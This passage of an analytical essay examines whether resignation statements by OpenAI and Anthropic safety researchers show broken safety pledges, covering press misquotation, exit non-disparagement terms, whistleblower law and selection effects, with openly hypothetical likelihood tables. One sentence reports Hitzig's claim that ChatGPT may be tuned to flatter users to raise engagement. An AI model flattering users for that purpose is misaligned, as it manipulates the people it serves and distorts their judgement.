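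Zvi and TIME make the evidence look stronger than it is, though they may well be right about what happened. Leike co-led the team and signed the pledge, so a statement under his own name that OpenAI broke it would be among the best possible testimony. But he complained only of shortages, and it was several unnamed people who alleged a breach. Their allegation may corroborate his account, but a reader who has already attributed it to him will count it twice.

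### Brundage: from "not ready" to "broke a pledge"

Miles Brundage announced his departure on 23 October 2024, after more than six years at OpenAI, where he had most recently advised the executives and the board on AGI readiness. The statement people remember comes from Brundage, in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, where he asks himself how OpenAI and the world are doing on readiness. "In short," he answers, "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and he adds that the world isn't either. (A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable AI models.)

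He immediately adds that he doesn't think the statement is controversial among OpenAI's leaders, and he distinguishes it from the question of whether OpenAI and everyone else are on course to be ready when it matters. He doesn't answer that question with a yes or no. He writes that it depends on how safety and security culture develop, how regulation affects companies' incentives, and how hard safety turns out to be. He counts recent additions to OpenAI's board as steps in the right direction, but thinks the remaining gaps are large enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career.

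"Not ready" counts here as a value judgement, but one with a good deal of observation behind it, because Brundage had already told the executives and the board what he thought the gaps were. His remark about the leadership reports other people's views. He had some basis for it, since he thanks Sam Altman, among others, for commenting on drafts of the essay, though commenting on a draft isn't the same as agreeing with it. He doesn't forecast whether OpenAI will be ready in time.

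To get from this to a broken pledge, one needs an argument like the following:

1. Brundage wrote in October 2024 that OpenAI was not ready for AGI.
2. He was right.
3. OpenAI had pledged to be ready for AGI by October 2024.
4. Therefore OpenAI broke a pledge.

Anyone can check the first premise. The second is plausible, given Brundage's job and his belief that the leadership would agree. Readers supply the third without noticing, and Brundage offers nothing to support it. He mentions no date by which OpenAI had promised to be ready. He describes OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, but a mission isn't a pledge, and this one has no deadline.

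One could try to repair the argument by assuming a more believable promise, such as a promise to be ready by the time AGI arrives. The argument would then need another premise, that AGI had arrived or that OpenAI could no longer be ready in time. A student who isn't ready in October for an exam in June hasn't broken a promise to pass it, though she may be badly behind and her tutor may be right to worry. Brundage set aside the corresponding question of whether OpenAI was on track.

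His wording makes the repair harder still. He finds "AGI" an overloaded term that suggests a sharper line than exists, and he uses "ready for AGI" as shorthand for readiness to develop, deploy and govern "increasingly capable AI systems" safely, securely and beneficially. The standard for readiness under that definition changes as the systems improve, so there may never be a day when everyone can check whether a company has met it.

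A lab can also be unready without having broken a pledge. Brundage said that no frontier lab was ready, and that the world wasn't either. If being unready were enough for a breach, then the world, which made no pledge, would be in breach, and so would every frontier lab, regardless of what it had promised.

A statement like his could help show whether a company broke one kind of pledge. Suppose a company promises not to train or deploy models above some level of capability until certain safeguards are in place, as Anthropic did in the policy it had at the time. If the company had already passed that level and an insider wrote that the safeguards for it weren't in place, the statement would be strong evidence of a breach. Brundage wrote nothing so specific about any company. When he discusses companies cutting corners on safety, he notes that he isn't commenting on OpenAI in particular.

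So on the question of whether OpenAI broke some particular pledge, his statement has a likelihood ratio close to 1. He would very probably have written that nobody was ready whether OpenAI had kept all its promises or broken several. The rest of the essay, if anything, points mildly away from a breach. He advises most people who are considering a job at OpenAI to take it, and says he is excited to see the company "continue to ramp up investment in safety culture and processes". Leike had written five months earlier that "safety culture and processes" had taken a back seat. Brundage may or may not have meant to echo him, but two safety leaders from the same company used the same phrase and gave readers quite different impressions, which is what one should expect from judgements. (Brundage was also still an employee when he published, so some politeness is to be expected.)

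### The closing of the AGI Readiness team

OpenAI disbanded Brundage's team when he left, and Rafieyan reported both events in *Another safety researcher is leaving OpenAI*. Brundage said the economic researchers, until recently a sub-team of his, moved under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. He said the others went to various teams, and that he was working with a colleague, Josh Achiam, to hand over some projects to Mission Alignment, a group Achiam was building.

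The closure looked bad because it came five months after the end of the Superalignment team, but it broke a commitment only if OpenAI had made one. The five questions used for the 20% pledge help here, including whether anyone speaking for the company had promised to keep such a team, with how many people or how much compute, and until when. Brundage cites no such promise. He led the team and had good reason to remember one, so his silence is some evidence that none was made, though he wasn't trying to make a case against OpenAI. Unless someone finds such a promise in OpenAI's own words, the closure is a reorganisation that people may reasonably dislike. Closing the Superalignment team early was different because it put a stated promise in doubt.

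A company that never promised to keep a team may still have committed itself to the team's work. Where it did, a critic who says it broke that commitment has to show that the work stopped. Some of the work clearly continued. Brundage credits the teams he led with driving the first several system cards, the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its models, and David Robinson oversaw such reports on 12 launches before he resigned in 2026. It is less clear whether the projects that went to Achiam continued. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI later broke up that group too, moved its seven employees elsewhere and gave Achiam the title of chief futurist.

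Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke a pledge by closing either team. But counting the Superalignment team, OpenAI has closed three groups concerned with the long-term effects of AI, and that record is relevant to how far one should trust a future promise that relies on such a group. Rosie Campbell, who left later in 2024, mentioned the closure of the AGI Readiness team when explaining why she thought she could do more elsewhere. Her statement is good evidence that the closure mattered to her, but she did not claim that OpenAI had promised to keep the team.

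### What Brundage wrote about publishing

Brundage left OpenAI partly because of its limits on publishing, though the press made more of them than he did. He wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and people reviewed its output "from so many different angles", that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about. He had not always agreed with the company's position on reviewing publications. He thought it reasonable for companies to have some constraints, and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy, but he concluded that for him the constraints had "become too much".

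Fortune (2024) reported Brundage's statement as meaning that OpenAI had placed "increasingly restrictive limits" on what he could say in published research. That reading is understandable, since "have become too much" suggests that something changed, but Brundage doesn't say what. The rules may have tightened, as Fortune reported, but it may also be that more people had started to review each paper or that he wanted to write about more sensitive subjects.

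Here again, the complaint would amount to a breach only if OpenAI had made a promise, for example that its policy researchers could publish what they liked. Brundage doesn't mention one, and he can't have thought the restrictions were secret, since he helped to write them. His account is more relevant to how much outsiders can learn from research that AI companies publish about themselves. He thought people were right to question policy ideas from industry because of the money involved, and that his own analysis had surely had some bias despite his efforts. He also reported that OpenAI had offered funding and early access to models for his next project, with no review before publication, and that he had not yet decided whether to accept.

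### Two statements from February 2026

Mrinank Sharma and Zoë Hitzig resigned from rival companies in the same week, and their statements are good to practice on because they differ so much. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous* contrasted his "vague, unnamed crisis" with her objection to something real and imminent.

Mrinank Sharma's letter, which he published with footnotes as *Why I Left Anthropic*, contains very few claims about Anthropic. He lists his own work there, praises his colleagues' kindness and willingness to make hard decisions, and writes that he has achieved what he wanted to. His warning that "the world is in peril" is a judgement about the world. The only passage that could bear on a broken pledge is his remark that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He says he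 had seen this in himself, in society and in the organisation, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

This is worded as an observation, since he says he saw it. But he doesn't say what anyone did, when, or under pressure from whom, or even that people at Anthropic gave in. Without a specific act, readers have nothing to compare with a pledge. Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics", which is right as far as the pledge question is concerned.

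South First (2026) observed that when someone in Sharma's position leaves publicly, people tend to jump from "signal" to "scandal". Nothing in his letter suggests that he had seen and been troubled by drafts of Anthropic's new safety policy, which dropped the old pause commitment and took effect 15 days after his last day. Even if he had, he would have been objecting to a revision that Anthropic was about to announce.

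Hitzig is much more concrete. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026), she left on a Monday and published her reasons in The New York Times that week, just as OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT. The decision she criticises was public, so readers can confirm it without relying on her account. OpenAI had also published principles for the adverts. Hitzig summarises them in her essay, which the Indian outlet DT Next also carried: OpenAI would label the adverts clearly, put them at the bottom of answers and not let them influence the responses. Those principles are specific enough to count as pledges.

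Hitzig does not allege that OpenAI broke its principles for adverts. She believes that the first adverts "will probably follow those principles", but she worries about later ones because she thinks the company is building a business that creates strong incentives to override its own rules. She cites Facebook, which promised its users votes on policy changes and later abolished them. That is a reasonable argument for watching OpenAI closely. The essay is also slight evidence in OpenAI's favour about what it had already done with adverts by February 2026, since Hitzig had just resigned over them and still expected the company to keep its word at first.

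Hitzig comes closer to an allegation when she writes that the erosion of OpenAI's principles "may already be under way". She explains that those principles forbid optimising for engagement solely to bring in more advertising money, "but it has been reported" that the company optimises for daily active users anyway, likely by making the model more flattering. Although she spent two years at OpenAI working partly on how it built and priced its models, she relies on press reports here, so a reader who has already seen them learns little from her repeating them. The word "solely" also makes it very hard to show that OpenAI broke the principle, because a company that wants more daily users for several reasons, including advertising, hasn't broken it.

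### How the press changes the sentences

Reporters who covered these resignations often changed what the speakers had written. The changes were usually small and usually made the accusation stronger. They are easy to spot when you compare the article with the original statement, and there are often signs of them in the headline or first lines.

When comparing a news report with the original statement, it helps to check words of amount and frequency. Wccftech wrote that Leike's team "often struggled" to get computing resources, but his sentence, quoted directly underneath, begins with "Sometimes". A changed noun can also mislead. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News opens by saying that Leike thought "product safety" had taken a back seat, but he wrote "safety culture and processes". "Product safety" suggests the safety of things like ChatGPT, while Leike's team worked on systems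 that didn't exist yet, so a reader of the opening lines would look for the wrong kind of broken promise.

Headline writers also leave out some of the parties a speaker was judging. Futurism covered Brundage's essay under the headline "OpenAI's AGI Czar Quits, Saying the Company Isn't ready", in a version reposted in Lifeboat Foundation's *OpenAI's AGI Czar Quits* (2024). Brundage said this of OpenAI, its competitors and the world, so the headline turns a remark about a whole field into a charge against one firm. The phrase "quits, saying" also suggests that he left because OpenAI wasn't ready, but his stated reasons were freedom to publish, independence and a sense that he had done much of what he came to do.

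Causal claims deserve suspicion, because a speaker may mention two things without saying that one led to the other. Elliott, writing for the British broadcaster LBC, reported that Sharma was leaving because he faced "pressures to set aside what matters most". This reading has some support, since Sharma mentioned the pressures in the paragraph on why it was time to move on. But Sharma wrote that "we" face such pressures, and Elliott presented them as the reason for leaving when Sharma also named other motives, including a wish to write and perhaps study poetry.

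Quotation marks help, as long as the reader notices where they stop. In Goldman and Kahn's headline, OpenAI prioritises "shiny products" over AI safety, but only the two words in quotation marks are Leike's. The same article misquotes Leike as telling employees to act with the gravitas appropriate for what they're "doing", where he had written "building". That change is harmless, but adding "he said" to a paraphrase is riskier. Palazzolo, in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*, wrote that OpenAI's leaders had failed to give superalignment enough resources "and say over the company's work, he said". Leike wrote nothing in his thread about how much say his team had.

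It is mostly readers who turn forecasts into facts. The Decoder's headline gave Hitzig's reason for quitting as a lack of trust in OpenAI "to keep its own promises", which fairly summarizes her fear. But someone scrolling past is likely to come away thinking that OpenAI has already broken its promises about ads, when Hitzig expected it to keep them for now. Checking which tense the speaker used helps avoid this mistake.

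Stories about several departures at once are the least reliable. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* said that Sharma and Hitzig "both expressed grave concern about the erosion of guiding principles". Only Hitzig wrote about erosion. To support the claim about Sharma, the article says he was concerned about AI's capacity to "distort humanity". His letter mentions the possibility that AI assistants could "distort our humanity" as the subject of his final research project, which he included because he was proud of it. The article makes two people with different complaints about different companies seem to confirm each other.

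An omission is harder to detect than any of these because it leaves no odd word to notice. Hawley (2026), in *A 'World in Peril'*, presented Sharma's resignation letter as complete but left out its footnotes. In a footnote to the line about pressures to set aside what matters most, Sharma says he wrote about this in greater detail in two internal documents. He gives their titles and adds that he would like to share them, "but I am bound by internal confidentiality agreements". Readers of the version without footnotes would conclude that he had nothing more specific to report.

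## Finding out what the speaker was free to say

Many departing researchers have signed confidentiality agreements like Mrinank Sharma's, but few mention them. Until May 2024, someone leaving OpenAI could risk a great deal of money by mentioning one. A reader who doesn't know what a speaker was free to say may take silence as a sign that nothing happened or that something terrible did.

Three kinds of restraint are common, and they distort statements in different ways.

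A confidentiality duty forbids a researcher to reveal company information, usually even after she leaves, so she has to keep figures and documents out of her statement. She can perhaps write that her team was short of compute, but not that it received 4% of the company's chips in March, a detail that could settle whether the company broke a pledge.

A non-disparagement clause is a contract term that forbids criticism of the company, even if the criticism reveals no secret. If the researcher has signed one, she can't safely complain about the shortage at all. She can still thank her colleagues and wish everyone well, so her farewell reads as if she left happy.

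Vested equity is company shares, or share-like units, that an employee has already earned. If the company threatens to take it away, the employee has a financial reason to stay silent. The threat is stronger when the equity is most of what a person owns. A private company has further power over former staff because they usually need its cooperation to sell. Fortune's *‘I’m just stuck’* (July 2026) profiled a former OpenAI researcher with $700,000 of equity that he considered overvalued. Someone in that position has a reason to stay on good terms with the company even if no contract requires it.

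### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

OpenAI used all three restraints together. In the exit letter and General Release that OpenAI (2024) gave to people who resigned, it told them that they had to sign within 60 days to keep their vested units. A leaver who signed received nothing new in return, only the equity that he or she had already earned. The main terms were these:

- The leaver gave up all legal claims against OpenAI that the law allows a person to give up.
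- The leaver would keep OpenAI's information secret "at all times". OpenAI defined this information to include strategies, staffing, practices and operational procedures.
- The leaver would not make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to anyone, in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm" its reputation. The clause had no end date.
- The leaver would keep the terms themselves secret, except from a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family.
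- If the leaver broke these terms, OpenAI could take back the equity and recover its legal fees.

The amount of compute a safety team received would almost certainly count as secret under the second of these terms. Employees who refused to sign still weren't free to reveal it, because they had already signed a confidentiality agreement when they joined.

The ban on disparagement didn't quite cover all criticism. A departing employee could have argued that a sober account of a broken pledge wasn't "calculated to harm" anyone's reputation. But they would have had to argue this in private arbitration, where the loser normally pays the winner's legal fees. Their savings might have depended on the result, so few people may have wanted to try.

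The secrecy of the terms did the most damage to outsiders' ability to judge. If departing employees could have said that they had agreed not to criticise OpenAI, readers would have known to ignore the absence of criticism. Because they couldn't, readers could not tell from an uncritical farewell whether the writer was content or barred from criticising the company.

### How the terms became public

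The news site Vox first reported on the agreement on 17 May 2024, the day of Jan Leike's thread. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, wrote that it forbade former staff to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. After publication, OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that this was a change of policy as they understood it. When she asked whether it was, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

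Sam Altman responded on X the next day. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation" and said that OpenAI had never used it and was already changing the papers. He wrote that he had not known about the provision and should have.

On 22 May Vox published documents that made this harder to believe. On 10 April 2023 Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that holds OpenAI's employee equity, and they contained several clauses that allowed that company to cancel vested equity or stop people from selling it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, but his signature was on the exit letter. The signatures show that the company's leaders had been given the terms, but not that they had read every page.

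Vox also found that OpenAI had put more pressure on departing employees than its letter alone would suggest. In two cases, the papers expired after seven days. When one person asked for two more weeks, a representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". Another refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him new papers, this time threatening that unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasions when a private company lets people sell their shares. Altman could truthfully say that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, but permanently barring people from selling their equity would make it worth much less.

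That same day, OpenAI announced that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from existing clauses "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", that is, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. Senior people seem more likely than others to have negotiated mutual terms, so the release may not have covered every well-known leaver.

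The release removed most of the restraint on criticism, but OpenAI did not release anyone from confidentiality. From late May 2024, most former members of the Superalignment team could presumably write that OpenAI had treated them badly, but they still couldn't safely publish a table of their compute allocations, which would help show whether the company kept its 20% pledge.

Leike posted five days before the release. Since his last day was 16 May, he would still have had time to decide whether to sign, under either the 60-day or the seven-day deadline. He plainly felt able to criticise OpenAI. But his duty of confidentiality had probably begun when he joined, and it would explain why he wrote "struggling for compute" without saying how much his team received. It explains less well why he didn't write that OpenAI had broken its promise, since he could have alleged that without giving a figure.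 A careful lawyer might still have advised him against it, because anyone who knew the promise would have learned something about the allocation.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign. He valued his vested equity at roughly $1.7 million, according to a New York Times report reprinted by the NZ Herald, while TIME reported about $2 million. Both figures are estimates because the shares had no public market. Kokotajlo thought the equity made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

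He kept the equity. Piper's first report said he had had to surrender it, and many people still remember the story that way, but he confirmed later that month that he hadn't. His refusal is no less impressive, since he believed the money was gone when he made the decision.

Kokotajlo kept his freedom to criticise OpenAI by refusing, but this didn't free him to reveal its secrets. He said at the time that he still had confidentiality obligations from when he joined. He also said he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say, so his refusal was not a sign that he had a particular revelation ready.

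Kokotajlo later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel why he thought others had signed. Some of his friends had signed on their last day without reading all the papers, so they may not have noticed the clause. He imagined that others were persuaded that OpenAI would never dare to sue, so they could sign and criticise it anyway. He had heard this argument and found it powerful, but he was afraid of breaking the law.

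These explanations make it harder to draw conclusions from a signature. Someone who never noticed the clause will speak as freely as someone who never signed, and someone who thinks it is a bluff may do the same. Others will obey it strictly. An outsider who learns that a speaker signed knows what the speaker was risking, but has only weak evidence of how much the speaker held back.

Kokotajlo also described Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had left a little earlier. As Kokotajlo understood it, Aschenbrenner had been at OpenAI for less than a year and had no vested equity, so the company offered him some if he signed, and he refused. Non-disparagement agreements in exchange for a bonus are fairly common, and most people would find them less objectionable than a threat to take away past earnings. But the effect is similar for someone interpreting a farewell post, because in both cases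 the author is better off saying nothing critical.

### The letter, the complaint and Anthropic's terms

On 4 June 2024, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies signed it, 11 of them from OpenAI. They argued that as long as governments don't oversee these companies effectively, staff are among the few people who can hold them to account. They also argued that "broad confidentiality agreements" stop staff from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies.

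The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles. Companies would stop banning criticism about risks and stop punishing it by interfering with vested equity. They would provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They would support a culture in which people could criticise openly as long as they protected trade secrets. They would also not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

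Only the last of these principles would have helped anyone publish a compute figure, and only if the figure was relevant to risk. OpenAI had conceded most of the first principle two weeks earlier. The Decoder reported that OpenAI responded to the letter by pointing to an anonymous integrity hotline and a new safety committee that included Altman. A hotline may help a company correct itself, but outsiders don't learn what callers report.

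Six of the 13 signed anonymously, and two of those six had already left OpenAI. The company had already announced the end of its non-disparagement clauses, so the anonymous signers may have had other reasons for withholding their names, such as fear for their equity or careers, or a wish to avoid attention. An outsider therefore shouldn't assume that people feel free to speak as soon as a company releases them from such clauses.

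TIME reported that the controversy over the agreements also prompted whistleblowers to ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, to investigate. They argued that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from taking concerns to regulators, which would break SEC rules. The leaked General Release let people give information to government agencies but made them waive any money that an agency might win on their behalf. The complaint concerned reports to the authorities, so a win would not have given anyone the right to post OpenAI's secrets on X.

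Anthropic had used non-disparagement terms too. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote on the forum LessWrong that the company had routinely put them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity and had begun removing them in June. He added that people who had signed were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone who raised safety concerns.

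This disclosure helps in interpreting the Anthropic resignations of 2026. People who resign don't usually get severance pay, and the company had said it was dropping the terms anyway. Unless they signed something unusual, Sharma, Jacob Coxon and Shaya Zarkesh were probably free to criticise Anthropic, and Coxon and Zarkesh did. When Sharma explained what he couldn't share, he mentioned only confidentiality.

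### What the law protects

The signatories of the June 2024 letter complained that ordinary whistleblower laws "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. A company that breaks a voluntary promise about compute has usually not broken any law either, so an employee who reveals this may have no protection. Lawmakers have since tried to narrow this gap for AI, mostly by protecting people who report concerns to an authority.

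California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it protects employees of these models' developers whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract to stop them from reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for reporting one. The law covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person within the company, but not public posts.

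The law does apply to some pledges. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, and it protects employees who report violations. An Anthropic researcher who believed that the company was ignoring its published framework could therefore report this to the attorney general. An OpenAI researcher with evidence about the 20% pledge would have a weaker case, unless OpenAI had included the compute pledge in its framework or the shortage created the kind of danger the law covers.

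Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would protect people who report AI-related violations of federal law, security vulnerabilities, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. That last category would include some conduct that no law forbids. Employers could not make people sign these rights away. But the bill, too, covers only reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or people within the company, so it would not protect someone who posted their concerns straight to X.

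The European Union gives more protection to people who go public. Its AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act from August 2026. The directive can protect someone who goes public after reporting to an authority and getting no adequate response within a set time, usually three months. It can also protect someone who goes public at once if they have good grounds to believe that the public is in imminent or manifest danger, or that reporting to the authority would lead to retaliation or achieve nothing. A resignation thread could qualify, but only if it concerned a breach of EU law, and the protection would mainly help people who work in Europe.

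Legislatures amend laws like these, so the relevant version is the one in force on the day someone spoke. Whistleblower laws make it more likely that an authority will hear about a breach, but the public may hear nothing for years. A former employee who has already gone to a regulator may have been advised to keep quiet in public, and outsiders can't distinguish that silence from having nothing to report.

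### How much to infer from silence

Suppose a safety researcher leaves a company and never publicly alleges that it broke a pledge. The numbers below are invented to show how much a gag matters, and start from the same 40% suspicion as the earlier example.

| | Leavers who stay silent if there was a breach | Leavers who stay silent if there was none | Likelihood ratio of silence | A 40% suspicion becomes |
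|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gag in force | 90% | 95% | 0.95 | 39% |
| No gag | 50% | 90% | 0.56 | 27% |

The figures in the third column are below 100% because some people will allege a breach by mistake. With a gag in force, almost everyone keeps quiet whether or not the company broke its pledge, so one person's silence is hardly evidence either way. Without a gag, half of the leavers would have spoken up about a breach, so this person's silence is some evidence that the company kept its pledge.

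On these numbers, the silence of about 11 people under a gag is as much evidence as the silence of one person who was free to speak. Even this is too favourable to the company, because it assumes that the 11 decided independently. If they received the same papers and discussed them with each other, as they may have, their silence would count for less.

Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that of about 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI, only about 16 remained by August 2024. Silence from any of the other 14 or so isn't necessarily evidence in the company's favour. Those who left before May 2024 may have kept quiet to protect their equity. After May 2024, most of them could presumably criticise OpenAI without losing it, so their silence became more informative, but people also stay quiet because they have a new job or don't want journalists to call.

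It also helps to ask what is missing from the statement. Someone who has a duty of confidentiality but no non-disparagement clause is free to complain but not to give details. If that person never complains, the second row of the table is the better guide, but if they complain without giving figures, that omission should be treated more like the first row.

### Why vagueness isn't hidden proof

A vague statement from someone who has signed a restrictive agreement can have several explanations, but people who learn about these restraints sometimes assume that the speaker is hiding something terrible. William Saunders, who had worked on the Superalignment team, left OpenAI in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when someone asked him why. A person with a terrible secret might say this, but so might a person with an ordinary complaint and a restrictive contract, or one who wanted privacy.

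The same question came up about the June 2024 letter. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the New York Times was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that the charges might feel thin because employees' agreements forbade them to say more. But the signatories might instead have had few specific incidents to report and been worried mainly about where the companies were heading, and an outsider can't tell which explanation is right from the lack of detail alone.

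Readers shouldn't hold a lack of detail against a speaker who has a confidentiality duty, but they still don't have the detail. In the table, the duty moves the likelihood ratio of a vague statement back towards 1. The ratio could rise above 1 only if speakers were vague more often when the company had broken its pledge than when it hadn't, and a duty that applies in both cases gives no reason to expect that.

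If a detailed allegation would make a reader more confident that the company broke its pledge, then the absence of one must make the reader less confident, if only slightly. A reader who treats detail as evidence of a breach and vagueness as evidence of a cover-up will become more suspicious whatever the speaker writes, and so learns nothing from the statement.

A specific hint is better evidence than a vague statement. Sharma named two internal documents that he couldn't share, and people seldom claim to have such documents when they don't. His footnote is good evidence that the documents exist and that they discuss pressures on people's values at Anthropic. But they might contain examples of broken commitments, or they might be reflections on how hard it is to live by one's principles at a busy company. The footnote doesn't favour the first possibility enough to count as evidence about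 any particular pledge.

### Questions to ask about a speaker

Before deciding what to make of a statement or a silence, a reader should try to answer four questions:

1. What did the speaker sign, both on joining and on leaving? Nearly everyone at these companies will have signed a confidentiality agreement. The exit papers vary more, and some speakers reveal what was in them, as Kokotajlo did.
2. What has the company released the speaker from, and when? A release from non-disparagement leaves confidentiality in place, and OpenAI's release of May 2024 had an exception for mutual clauses. The date matters because a statement from before the release may have been more cautious than its author wanted.
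3. What did the speaker forfeit, or expect to forfeit? Someone who believed that speaking would cost $1.7 million was under much more pressure than someone who had already sold, whatever happened to the money afterwards.
4. Who else knew, and could any of them speak? If 20 people saw the compute figures and most were free to allege a breach, it means something if none did. If all 20 had the same gag, it means very little. Some may also have spoken without giving their names, as Fortune's sources on the 20% pledge did.

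## Allowing for who leaves, who speaks and why

Even if AI companies released former staff from every contract, the people outsiders hear from would not be typical of those who worked there. Before a resignation statement reaches a newspaper reader, somebody has to join the company, decide to leave, decide to criticise it publicly and catch a reporter's attention. Those who drop out at each step differ systematically from those who remain, and the resulting distortion is called a selection effect.

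Selection can make criticism common even at companies that keep their pledges, so a critical statement is weak evidence of a breach. Silence is also weak evidence that no breach happened, because selection can keep people quiet at companies that break their pledges. Most of the steps contribute to both effects.

### From the workforce to the headline

People who apply for AI safety jobs usually already think that advanced AI could end in disaster, and companies hire them partly for that reason. They are likely to judge an employer more strictly than other staff would, so a safety team will produce a fair amount of criticism even at a company that keeps its word. This can also be true outside safety teams. Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from very large amounts of data, but according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims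 about superintelligence*, he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic partly because of its reputation for putting safety first. Somebody who picks an employer for its principles is easier to disappoint than somebody who picks it for the salary. But people who distrust a company from the outset don't apply, so a new safety team consists mostly of people inclined to trust the company's leaders, and they may be slow to recognise a breach.

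Unhappy people leave more often than contented ones, so those who have left will on average think worse of the company than those who remain. But people also stay for reasons other than approval, such as shares they haven't earned yet or a belief that they can do more good from inside. Daniel Kokotajlo said in an interview for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that he still had friends working on AGI safety at the company. If any of them had seen OpenAI break a pledge, no resignation statement would have revealed it. He also warned those who remained about groupthink, because the majority and the incentives at a company shape what counts as a reasonable view there. Each critic who leaves makes the majority a little more favourable to the company, so asking only the remaining staff would bias the answer in the company's favour.

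Most people who leave publish nothing or a few lines of thanks, and some complain only to colleagues. The American Bazaar reports that Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher who left OpenAI in September 2025, wrote in an internal message that he was frustrated by the company's growing reluctance to publish research critical of AI use. Outsiders know this only because the message got out. Contracts, legal bills and worries about future employers discourage people from speaking, so this selection mostly hides breaches. But the people who do speak tend to feel strongly, and some want an audience for what they do next.

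The press and social media then spread some statements far more widely than others. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, while Jan Leike's drew 6.1 million and Mrinank Sharma's drew roughly 1 million in 48 hours. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, because by September 2026 the American public had turned against data centres and was ready to hear the worst about AI companies. He also describes what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the number of views is not evidence of whether a claim is right.

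Audience size was a particularly bad guide for the pledge question. Leike's thread was the only one of the three with a first-hand remark about a resource that a company had promised, and it got about a sixteenth as much attention as Coxon's. Human extinction attracts more attention than a quarterly chip allocation, so a former employee who can report only on the allocation might reach just a few specialists.

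Reporters can also make exits look closer together than they were. *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024), published on 15 May, reproduced a post by the AI critic Gary Marcus, who wrote that four prominent safety-focused people had left OpenAI "over the last week or so". Two of the four were Kokotajlo, who had left in April, and William Saunders, who had left in February. The post's timing suggests a walkout, when four departures over three months might just be turnover.

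### One exit among 100 staff

Suppose a company has 100 staff, any of whom might make a critical public exit, meaning that they resign and criticise the company in public. If the company has kept its pledge, each has a 2% chance of doing this in a given year, because people fall out with employers for all sorts of reasons. If it has broken the pledge, the chance is 5%. These rates are hypothetical, but they represent a case where a breach matters a great deal to staff, since it more than doubles each person's chance of making such an exit.

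Without a breach, each of the 100 people has a 98% chance of not making a critical exit during the year. The chance that none of them makes one is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one is about 87%. With a breach, each person's chance of not making one is 95%, and the chance of at least one rises to about 99%. The likelihood ratio is 99 divided by 87, or only about 1.1.

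| What the outsider knows about the year | Probability without a breach | Probability with a breach | Likelihood ratio | A 40% suspicion becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one critical exit | 87% | 99% | 1.1 | 43% |
| Exactly one critical exit | 27% | 3% | 0.1 | 7% |
| Five or more critical exits | 5% | 56% | 11 | 88% |

The middle row may be surprising. A breach would lead to five critical exits a year on average, so someone who knew there had been only one would have good reason to think a breach less likely. But an outsider who reads about one exit usually knows only that there was at least one, and should hardly change their mind.

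The ratio of 11 for five or more exits is right only if the exits are independent, meaning that one person's departure doesn't affect anyone else's chance of leaving and nothing affects everyone's chance at once. In practice, a team can follow a popular manager out, a rival can start hiring, or a share sale can let many people afford to quit in the same month. People who leave also encourage others to speak. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes at length from Coxon's thread, in which he asked researchers at AI labs, including his former colleagues, whether they should put their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions".

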